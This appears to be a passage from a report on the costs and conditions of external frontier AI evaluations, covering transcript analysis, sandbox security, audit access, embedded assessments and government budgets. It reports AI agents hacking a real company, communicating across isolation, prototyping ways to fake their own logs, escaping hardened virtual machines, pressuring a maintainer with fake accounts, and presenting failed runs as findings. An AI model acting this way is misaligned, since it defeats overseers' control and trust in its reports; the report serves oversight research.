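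The transcripts are far too long to read in full. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one run in which an agent built on Claude Opus 4.7 had to produce a machine-learning paper. The agent made 554 tool calls and started 79 sub-agents, and together they generated 13 million tokens, or nearly 10 million words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 650 hours to read it all, which would cost $36,000 to $62,500.

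Transect, a free tool from AISI, places an agent's whole run on one timeline and links each label to the passage it came from, so a reviewer can go straight to the relevant part. Its structural scanners extract facts that the software recorded, such as token use or the points where it summarized the transcript. Its judged scanners use a language model to classify what the agent was doing. In the research run, the labels showed mostly routine operations and writing, with little sign that the agent spent a sustained period developing hypotheses. A grader who saw only the finished paper might have missed this.

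Each family of tests, such as hacking exercises or research tasks, needs a configuration that describes the task and defines the behavior to look for. Writing one often requires help from subject experts. The examiner can reuse the configuration for later models, so most of the work is in the first round.

The labels may still be wrong. Transect can have one model judge a passage several times, or several models judge it separately, and report how far they agree. But models with the same blind spot can agree on a wrong label. Pilditch and colleagues point out that agreement doesn't show that a label is correct, and that showing this normally takes an expert's judgment.

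Even a good judge model produces many false alarms when cheating is rare. Suppose agents cheat in 1% of 3,000 runs, and the judge catches 90% of the cheating but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It will flag 27 real cases and about 149 false ones, and miss three. The examiner can then read about 176 transcripts instead of 3,000, but also has to sample the unflagged ones to learn how much the judge misses. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from the US government's testing center, CAISI, describes a similar use of AI tools to find and fix cases of cheating in the center's own tests.

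A serious investigation takes much more. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free API credits. Those 18 person-days would cost about $14,000 at the top of Epoch AI's pay range, so the credits were worth nearly 30 times as much as the on-site labor.

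The agents had also researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts, and had working prototypes for faking some entries. An examiner should therefore record an agent's activity from outside its environment, where it can't reach the log.

The report also takes time. The Hugging Face investigators planned one two-day visit but returned twice as questions about the data came up, and METR published four weeks after the first visit. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR then had to explain which of its conclusions depended on evidence that readers couldn't see.

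### Containing the agents

AISI also had an incident in July, during a hacking test in which it had given agents internet access because real attackers would have it. According to AISI (2026), Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt did no real-world harm, but AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests.

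*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (October 1, 2026) describes how AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reassessed how it designs the tests and their environments. Several AISI teams worked on this for roughly two months, with help from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. Few outside groups could commit that much staff time to security. AISI calls the work the first phase of a continuing effort and said it could resume most of its testing, which implies that some was still on hold.

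Other cases suggest that this wasn't limited to one model or institute. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident in which agents tried to exploit Epoch AI's website during someone else's alignment test.

Blocking internet access in the usual way may not be enough. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes security experts who think the most capable hacking models may need testing environments with no outside connection, because OpenAI's agents got around its network restrictions. OpenAI has since built offline environments and used its strongest models to attack them. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape from hardened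 virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. A small non-profit's first attempt will probably have holes too, and the non-profit may not have the strongest models to search for them.

An examiner can completely isolate an open-weight model by running it on disconnected machines. A closed model runs on the developer's servers, so the testing program needs a connection to them. The examiner can still disconnect the computers the agent controls from the internet and let the testing program pass only text between them and the model. Those computers then need local copies of any software and documents the task requires. This takes extra work and makes the test less realistic, but after July it's hard to justify giving a capable hacking agent free access to the internet.

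The Australian government's November 2026 guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, recommends working out in advance how an agent could misuse its tools, using credentials that expire quickly, and rehearsing the emergency shutdown. It warns against relying only on prompts or on the model's own safeguards. That advice matters particularly for examiners, because they often test models with the safeguards reduced or off.

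The test environment can also reveal information to the agent being tested. In an April experiment, an agent inside AISI's sandbox identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such leaks compromise the institute's privacy and could also distort the results, because an agent that knows a safety institute is testing it may behave better than usual.

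### Test material and weights

Examiners also have to protect their private test questions. When the model is closed, the examiner sends every question to the developer's servers, so confidentiality depends on an agreement with the developer. With an open model, the examiner can keep the questions on the same disconnected machines as the weights.

The weights need protection if they are closed, or if the examiner has trained an open model to be more dangerous. Limiting outgoing traffic makes large weights slow to steal. Copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes takes about 21 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, but more than two weeks at 10 megabits per second, which is long enough for someone to notice. A one-gigabyte adapter would take only 13 minutes at the slower speed. After adversarial fine-tuning of an open model, the adapter is therefore the easiest part to steal, and a thief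 can download the rest legally.

In January 2026, the UK government issued a call for information on the wider problem of securing AI infrastructure.

### Teams and pay

The teams that do this work are small. When the future chair of AISI joined the UK government in June 2023, the responsible department had one AI researcher. Less than a year later, AISI had more than 30 technical researchers and described itself as one of the largest safety evaluation teams in the world (AISI, 2024). METR lists 11 contributors to its November update, and the report on Epoch AI's October test has three authors.

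Ten people on Epoch AI's advertised salaries would cost $1.15 million to $2 million a year, before taxes, benefits and equipment. Developers recruit from the same pool. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that AISI has attracted top technical people even though it pays less than the private sector. An institute with access to unreleased models can offer unusually interesting work to make up for lower pay, but a university or small non-profit would find that harder. If competition with developers forced an examiner to pay each of those ten people $200,000 more a year, its salary bill would at least double.

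### What AI agents can take over

AI now does some of this work well. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from its test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch AI has also partly automated chart-making in its own work. AISI's engineers have used frontier models to look for misconfigurations in their research platform.

People still need to do the harder parts of the work. In METR's November update, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the evaluations useful. Hong and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra set the token budget for a pilot experiment so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. That mistake would be serious in an outside examination.

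Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) warns that coding agents may misread data, make unjustified assumptions or pick examples that suit their conclusions, and that these errors are not apparent in the final output. Transluce therefore has the agent write its analysis as a series of steps that a person can inspect. This makes checking faster, but the person must know enough to recognize a bad step.

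Grading is the riskiest job to hand over to a model. In METR's tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A judge model from the same family as the model under test may also share its weaknesses and overlook its mistakes, so an examiner should use one from another developer where possible.

Experts can measure a judge's reliability by regrading a random sample of results without seeing its scores. If they agree with it on 90% of 200 pass-or-fail results, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points. At 15 minutes per result, regrading takes 50 hours and costs $2,800 to $4,800. The examiner should repeat the check for each new model, because a judge that was reliable on earlier transcripts may miss new ways of cheating.

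## Can deeper access replace compute, or compute replace access?

An examiner who can't see a model's activations may be able to compensate by running more tests, and one with little money may need fewer tests if the developer gives them access to the model's internals. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how well these substitutions work in three small audits. More queries and a larger probe mattered most for measuring bias, while access mattered most for catching faked answers and lies.

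### How the study works

The auditor in each experiment is a probe. Here that means a small neural network that receives whatever the auditor can get from the model, sometimes only its outputs, and tries to answer the audit question. The method has six steps:

1. Choose an audit task, such as telling lies from honest replies, and a score for doing it well.
2. Collect examples with known answers, and keep some back for testing.
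3. Set several levels of each resource. Access starts with the model's output, then adds its raw scores, then its hidden layers one at a time, from the output back toward the input. Data is the number of queries to the model. Compute is the number of parameters in the probe.
4. Train and test a probe on every combination of the three.
5. Repeat this with other probe designs and keep the best score for each combination.
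6. Draw curves through the combinations that score equally well.

Each curve connects combinations of access and queries that give the same result. If a curve connects a point with little access and many queries to one with more access and few queries, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the data axis, extra queries add nothing. Goyal and colleagues ran each combination 64 times with different random choices because the result of training a small network depends partly on chance.

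### Bias, faked answers and lies

The first audit estimated a fairness gap, which is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to have gaps of different sizes. The probe received 4 to 100 queries with the classifier's answers and estimated the gap. Using a larger probe reduced the average error by 0.02 to 0.10, on a scale where the largest possible gap is 1. More queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10, provided the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03, which is expected because the gap depends only on the classifier's outputs.

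In the second audit, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers and chose substitute inputs that were close to the real ones but that the classifier gave the opposite answer with similar confidence, so the faked answers looked plausible. They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random faked answer above a random honest one. Probes that saw only the classifier's yes-or-no prediction scored 0.50, no better than guessing, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, the raw score added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing and the first layer 0.05, for a total of about 0.69. Access beyond the prediction was therefore necessary here, but far from sufficient at the average budget. Going beyond about 100 queries per classifier made little difference.

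The third audit used four real language models with 24, 27, 70 and 72 billion parameters, from Mistral, Google, Meta and Alibaba. The examples came from Liars' Bench, a public collection. Some prompts included an instruction to deceive the user about whether a statement was true, and a wrong answer counted as a lie only if the model normally got that statement right. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction to deceive. The table shows the average AUROC; the first figure is calculated from the reported gain.

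| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The audit did slightly better with one hidden layer and 100 transcripts than with no hidden layers and 30 times as many transcripts. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. A developer could therefore give an examiner most of what this audit needs by returning one layer's activations, without sharing any weights.

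Access to one layer can save a lot of money if people have to label the examples. If an expert needs 15 minutes to decide whether a reply is a lie, then at the salaries Epoch AI advertises, labeling 3,000 transcripts costs $41,000 to $72,000 and labeling 100 costs $1,400 to $2,400, a saving of roughly $40,000 to $70,000. In the study itself, the labels cost almost nothing because the researchers knew which prompts were requests to lie.

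The benefit of full access also varied between models. From the reply text alone, the probes scored 0.78 on Mistral's model and 0.91 on Google's. Full access added 0.21 on Mistral's model but only 0.08 on Google's. On Mistral's model, more data could make up for missing hidden layers. A regulator who set an access requirement after testing one model might get it wrong for another.

All these scores come from testing the probes on the kind of lie they were trained on. When Goyal and colleagues tested them on other kinds, such as a model denying that it knows something when a user says they want to do harm, the average score with maximum data and full access fell from 0.99 to 0.67. On one kind, where pressure from the user makes the model choose a different answer, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Beyond about 560 transcripts, more training data generally made the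 probes worse at detecting unfamiliar lies, probably because they were learning details of the familiar ones. Examiners rarely have labeled samples of the lies that worry them most, so their probes would probably score closer to 0.67 than to 0.99.

### How far the results reach

The amounts of compute in this study are far smaller than those in an examination budget. The largest lie-detection probe had 30,000 parameters. Training it on 3,000 transcripts, with 100 passes through them, takes 6 × 30,000 × 3,000 × 100 = 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, about a quarter of what Kimi K3 uses to write one token. The largest probe in the study had only 200,000 parameters. The finding that compute helps little with lie detection therefore doesn't show whether $100,000 of agent runs or fine-tuning could replace access to activations. The results for data are more relevant, since examiners use tokens to run queries.

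The first two audits also differ from a frontier examination in scale. Each classifier has 865 parameters, calculated from the layer sizes in the paper, so the largest fairness probe was more than 200 times the size of the model it was auditing. Goyal and colleagues also trained the fairness probes on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they already knew, while someone auditing a frontier model has one model and doesn't know the answer. Goyal and colleagues present the method as a tool for researchers in a controlled setting, and acknowledge that nobody knows how the curves behave for larger models and other audit tasks.

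The curves may also overstate how well the probes perform, because each point shows whichever of the 64 runs scored best on the test examples. An auditor can't choose a run that way without already knowing the answers.

The lesson from the fairness audit should still carry over to large models, because it follows from what the auditor is measuring. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a chatbot says yes more often to one group than to another, with a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The number of questions per group is at most:

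*2 × 0.25 × (1.96 ÷ 0.02)² ≈ 4,800*

The two groups together need about 9,600 questions, which would cost about $2,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's November prices. An examiner with an ordinary account can do that, and seeing the activations would save little.

### When someone has hidden the answer

More queries are a weaker substitute for deeper access when the behavior is hard to trigger. Goyal and colleagues recount a 2025 auditing game, published as *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, in which teams investigated a model with a hidden objective. Teams with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model through its API, the interface customers use, did not.

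This supports giving examiners deeper access, but only one team was limited to API access, and it lacked both the weights and the training data. The result can't show which of the two mattered more, or whether the team would have succeeded with a much larger token budget. The difference between weights and training data matters in practice because they are separate requests. Anyone who downloads Kimi K3 gets its weights but not the data Moonshot AI trained it on.

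Seeing inside the model doesn't always help so much. Goyal and colleagues also cite a study in which deception probes with access to a model's internals only weakly outperformed those without it. In the sandbagging game described earlier, further training was the most reliable method. The most useful kind of access therefore depends on what the examiner suspects, and a developer that offers activations but refuses fine-tuning may be withholding the more useful kind.

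### Levels of access and assurance

Examiners and developers need a common way to describe how much access a test had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They believe these levels match the standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The last column shows which kinds of work in this report correspond to each level.

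| Level | Access and information | When it might suit | Work it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | inputs and outputs, minimal information | a minor update or a low-risk model | inference sweeps |
| AL2 | some internals, substantial information | a significant jump in ability | probes, fine-tuning on the examiner's data |
| AL3 | full internals, comprehensive information | a step change in ability | steering, circuit tracing, custom training objectives |

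Developers can grant some valuable kinds of access without exposing the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues classify a version of the model trained without refusals, its raw reasoning, and the ability to switch off safety filters as black-box access. In tests of dangerous abilities, these may be more useful than access to activations, because the examiner no longer has to work out whether a model that fails a task is unable to do it or refusing.

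Developers have reasons to be careful about granting higher levels of access. Even the probabilities a model gives to possible next words can reveal details of its design, and an examiner's fine-tuning data could help an attacker if it leaked. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage much of this risk by keeping the weights on their own servers and letting examiners work through a controlled interface.

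Brundage and colleagues rate how much confidence an audit justifies on a different scale, the AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 matches the best current practice. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At that level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. An examiner with full access to a model's activations could still be at a low assurance level if they had to trust the company about which model it was.

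### Working inside the developer

An embedded assessment gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the on-site inspections already common in nuclear power, banking and food production. Embedded assessment largely removes the choice between access and compute, because the examiner can use the developer's machines as well as see its data. The examiner also doesn't need a secure facility for the weights, because they stay on the developer's premises.

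In the first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. At Epoch AI's advertised salaries, three weeks of work (120 hours) costs $6,600 to $11,500. Outside testers couldn't have found the same vulnerabilities on any budget, because the monitoring system isn't part of any product Anthropic sells.

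Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) similarly argues that testing a finished model would have been too late to catch the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion, as it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator. But the point is hard to dispute, because most of the agents involved in the breach ran on a research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release.

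Larger assessments began in the autumn. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is two years of work for one person, or $230,000 to $400,000 at Epoch AI's salaries, which is more than most of the compute bills in this report. Embedding therefore reduces an examiner's need for chips but not for staff.

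These pilots may offer less than the companies promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the arrangement doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

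### The Hugging Face investigation

When METR investigated the Hugging Face breach from inside OpenAI, its three investigators saw about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. An outsider with $400,000 could have bought as many tokens as OpenAI gave the investigators, but would not have had the transcripts. An ordinary account would also have made the analysis harder, because OpenAI's safety filters at first interfered with it and the company had to provide a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

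OpenAI also set many of the terms. It and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had requested. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later attack on its own systems. The investigation also didn't cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern or how it arose in training. The investigators couldn't query the main model involved, so they couldn't test their explanations by putting it in a similar situation. OpenAI said it had blocked its own researchers from using the model too.

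OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the work. It allowed the investigators to publish 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. METR won the right to state whether the redactions mattered, and wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but METR's assurance is still better than OpenAI's would be.

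The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence, but they could challenge gaps in it. They first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a much fuller set. METR then tried to trace 100 random messages between the agents to transcripts, and concluded that the agents in its data had sent well over 95% of the relevant messages. An examiner can use this kind of sampling to check whether a developer has handed over most of the records, as long as the two sets of records come from different sources.

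Free computing power had its own drawback. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Those agents wrote more than 1,000 pages of analysis and made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and METR couldn't rule out that they had deliberately misled it. Using another developer's model would have been safer, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor's model process its confidential data.

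METR takes no payment from OpenAI for such work, but it needs developers to keep inviting it. It admits knowing that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators, and that this affected some judgment calls in drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. The same pressure probably affects other investigators, few of whom are so candid about it.

To limit this pressure, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for full editorial control, no payment that depends on the findings, no other significant business with the developer, and openness about the terms of access. Charnock, Williams and colleagues would let developers redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and want evaluators to say whether each redaction affects their conclusions. Terms like these cost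 almost nothing compared with staff or chips. But evaluators would still depend on the developer to invite them back, and having several evaluators at each company would help only if the company couldn't easily drop the critical ones.

### Money that an examiner can't spend in time

An examiner who tests from outside can have enough money and still run out of time. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some testers now get days with a model before its release, where they used to get weeks. Researchers often share a single connection with other testers, and the developer limits how much text it can process. The most an examiner can spend is then:

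*maximum spend = tokens allowed per minute × minutes available × price per token*

Suppose a developer allows 2 million tokens per minute and four groups share them equally for five days. Each group can use 500,000 × 7,200 = 3.6 billion tokens, which cost about $4,900 at the $1.35 per million calculated earlier for Fable 5.2. That model used 28.6 billion tokens in one pass of Artificial Analysis' index, so each group could complete only about an eighth of a pass, even if it had $1 million to spend. A full pass would take about 40 days at that rate, or 71 minutes at the 400 million tokens per minute that OpenAI eventually gave the Hugging Face investigators.

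The length of the pass depends heavily on whether the limit counts cached tokens. If it doesn't, and 90% of the input comes from the cache, only about 3.1 billion tokens count and the pass takes a little over four days. An examiner should settle this before the testing window opens.

The EU code says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5 got one week. A week is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones, fix a broken scaffold or repeat a failed experiment. Some tests cannot fit in a week whatever the budget, such as Epoch AI's 19-day attempt to rebuild a large program. Examiners can save time by preparing on an older model, although the new one may break the scaffold or behave unexpectedly.

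A longer window also gives the developer more time to change the model before release. Embedding examiners in the company would help, because they can follow the changes and repeat only the affected tests.

Companies also give examiners time before release voluntarily, unless a law requires it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, evaluators have to "stay on their good side", and that this leads to short windows and tight limits. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a security hole, but if OpenAI releases the model in the meantime, customers will be using it before they can read the examiners' findings.

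## Do government budgets for AI oversight match these needs?

Examining ten frontier models in depth would cost a government agency between $9 million and $62 million a year, according to the estimate below. The US government gave its testing center, CAISI, up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and the UK's AISI has about $80 million a year. CAISI could pay for a program at the low end of that range with almost nothing left over, while AISI could pay for one at the high end if it spent most of its budget on testing.

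### The American money

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. President Trump signed the department's 2026 spending act on January 23, nearly four months into the fiscal year, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026). Federal Budget IQ, which tracks federal spending, quotes the statement that accompanied the spending agreement. The statement directs at least $55 million to NIST's AI research and allows up to $10 million for work through the center, so NIST could give the center less.

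The administration wants to raise the center's budget from $11 million to $28 million for 2027, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), slides from two NIST officials. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (House Science Committee, 2026) gives the new total as $27 million. The difference is probably due to accounting, since the committee lists $16.053 million for expanding the center and another $0.947 million for adjustments to existing AI programs, and adding both to the $11 million gives $28 million.

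About $11 million of the increase would go to evaluating American and foreign AI systems, and $5 million to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models. The request includes 34 new posts for AI work. The $16.053 million increase works out to $472,000 per post, more than twice the top salary Epoch AI advertises for an evaluation researcher, so it should leave a good deal of money for computing and contracts.

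The rest of NIST would shrink. Funding for its laboratory programs would fall from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, and for its biotechnology work from $57 million to $38 million. The biotechnology cut could weaken the center's tests for biological risks if the center relies on NIST's biologists.

Congress authorizes the amount an agency may receive and separately appropriates the money. A bill by Rep. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would authorize $20 million a year for the center from 2027 to 2032, less than the administration has requested for 2027 alone. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously in June. Obernolte called the $20 million insufficient and proposed raising it to $100 million a year and removing a cap on how many technical experts the center could hire.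 He withdrew both proposals, conceding that nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needs. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also supports a higher figure but didn't name one.

Neither decision was final by mid-November. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* described AI legislation as stuck in September. Congress passed a bill that averted a shutdown in October, but Senate appropriators didn't release their 2027 bill for the Commerce Department until November 12 (Smith, 2026, *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*). The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $1.1 billion for NIST without a separate figure for the center. According to Gates and Szakal, the House version gives NIST's laboratory programs slightly less than the administration requested.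 Temporary spending bills normally continue the previous year's amounts, so CAISSI probably entered December with a budget of about $10 million a year.

### The British money

AISI's annual budget is harder to determine. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, says CAISI's $10 million is about one-eighth of what its British counterpart gets. That implies AISI gets about $80 million, or £60 million at October's exchange rate.

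HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI on October 24, which Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts to $161 million. The announcement doesn't say how many years the money covers. Assuming existing funding stays in place, the new money would raise AISI's budget by two-thirds if spread over three years, at about $54 million a year, or triple it if spent in one.

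The same package includes up to £200 million in AI model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic for a new biosecurity laboratory, not for AISI. At list prices, the credits are worth more than three years of AISI's current budget, which shows that developers can offer computing much more cheaply than governments can buy it.

AISI can also use Britain's public supercomputers, so its cash budget understates its computing power.

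### Other institutes

Few other governments spend on this scale. In 2024 Canada announced C$50 million over five years for its AI safety institute, or C$10 million (roughly US$7 million) a year. The EU's AI Office enforces EU rules for general-purpose models and can buy outside technical help. In 2025 the European Commission offered contracts worth about €9 million for assistance with AI safety, close to CAISSI's annual budget. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of computing equipment dedicated to its work.

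### A yearly budget for ten models

Suppose an agency examines ten frontier models a year, fewer than OpenAI and Anthropic together released in 2026. The table gives a low and a high budget for this, using the unit costs from earlier sections. Where prices change quickly, it uses those from October and November 2026.

| Item | Low assumption | Low cost | High assumption | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
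| Tokens | one broad benchmark pass, one claim about rare behavior and 1,000 long agent runs per model | $2.2 million | three passes, nine claims and 1,000 week-long tasks per model | $14.0 million |
| Fine-tuning | three open models, simple tasks | $0.5 million | all ten models, agent tasks | $4.9 million |
| Interpretability hardware | 32 H100s for six months | $0.4 million | 64 B300s all year | $6.1 million |
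| Research staff | 30 people | $4.8 million | 100 people | $28.0 million |
| New tasks and human trials | task writing, people timed on week-long tasks | $0.4 million | task writing, people timed on month-long tasks, one uplift trial | $2.6 million |
| Security | five engineers | $0.8 million | 15 engineers and $2 million of equipment | $6.2 million |
| **Total** | | **$9.1 million** | | **$61.8 million** |

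The token costs are calculated as if every model were as expensive to test as Claude Fable 5.2. In the low case, testing each model costs $35,000 for the benchmark pass, $114,000 for 3,000 agent runs to support one claim about rare behavior, and up to $67,500 for 1,000 runs of 50 million tokens, or $216,500 in all. In the high case, the total is 3 × $35,000 + 9 × $114,000 + $270,000 = $1.4 million per model. Many models are much cheaper to test, so these figures are probably too high for a realistic mix, but they leave out judge models and the machines the agents work on.

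For fine-tuning, the low case includes five reinforcement learning runs on each of three open models, at $150,000 per model. The high case includes ten models at $490,000 each. It assumes that the developers of closed models cooperate and charge about what Fireworks AI charges for Kimi K3, which may be optimistic.

The hardware costs about $6.5 million: $407,808 for the 32 H100s (6 × $67,968) and about $6.08 million for the 64 B300s (64 × $10.85 × 8,760 hours). An agency with time on a public supercomputer could save most of this.

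Staff costs are based on the salaries Epoch AI advertises, $115,000 to $200,000, plus 40% for taxes, benefits and equipment. The total per person is $161,000 in the low case and $280,000 in the high case. A team of thirty, roughly the size of AISI's technical team in early 2024, provides three people per model.

Both cases include 5,000 hours of writing new tasks, at $55 an hour in the low case and $96 in the high case. The low case adds $120,000 to have people attempt 20 week-long tasks. The high case adds $480,000 to have people attempt month-long tasks, and $1.6 million for pay in a trial large enough to detect a doubling of novices' success in the laboratory.

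The security estimate is the least certain because institutes don't publish what they spend on security. AISI needed several teams for about two months to repair its test environment after July's incident, which suggests that five engineers is close to the minimum.

Researchers and security engineers are the largest expense, at 62% of the low budget and 52% of the high one. Paying each of the 115 people $200,000 more, to compete with AI companies, would raise the high budget to about $85 million.

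### Comparing the budgets

OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000. The last column of the table shows how many researchers could use AI at that rate if each budget were spent on nothing else.

| Yearly budget | Amount | Share of the high budget | Researchers' AI use covered |
|---|---|---|---|
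| CAISSI, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 16% | 17 |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million | 32% | 33 |
| CAISSI, 2027 request | $28 million | 45% | 47 |
| AISI, before the new money | about $80 million | 130% | 133 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 162% | 167 |

CAISI's 2026 budget barely covers the low case. It leaves less than $1 million for everything else the agency does, including offices, legal work and technical standards, so in practice it could test fewer than ten models at that depth. The 2027 request would cover three times the low case but less than half of the high case. AISI could afford the high case, though it also funds outside research and writes software that other examiners use for free.

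The comparison with OpenAI overstates the company's actual cost, because OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but an outside agency usually does pay them. If each of the 30 researchers in the low budget used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher, their use would cost $18 million a year, twice the whole budget, not including the cost of testing models. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach used $400,000 in credits over 18 person-days, or about $22,000 per person per day, roughly nine times OpenAI's median.

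Finding a flaw in a model takes much less work than building the model, so an examiner doesn't need to match a developer's spending. The gap in spending matters more when examiners have to read what the developer's agents have written. As those agents write more, a government team without its own AI will be able to check a smaller share of their output.

### What the money has bought

The joint UK-US test of Kimi K3 shows how much an institute can learn for a small computing bill. Park summarizes the results, which AISI and the American center published on July 23, four days before Moonshot AI released the weights. On a test of 41 flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for the earlier Chinese model GLM-5.2 and an average of 76.2% for the leading American models. Kimi K3 failed to run code of its choice through any of the flaws, while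 most American models with strong hacking skills did so through about 20.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated break-in to a company's network. The model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. It completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the American models, but it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens. At Moonshot's list prices, with 90% of the input cached and output making up 1% of the total, a million tokens cost about $0.71, so all ten attempts cost at most about $710. The simulated network, the staff who built it and the earlier results used for comparison cost far more. Ten attempts were arguably too few, because one success in ten is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Running 100 attempts would have cost no more than $7,100.

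The test couldn't prevent the release, but companies learned from it what Kimi K3 could do before anyone could download it. The model was well behind the best American models at hacking, but it could already break into a simulated company from start to finish, and its developer couldn't recall the weights once they were out.

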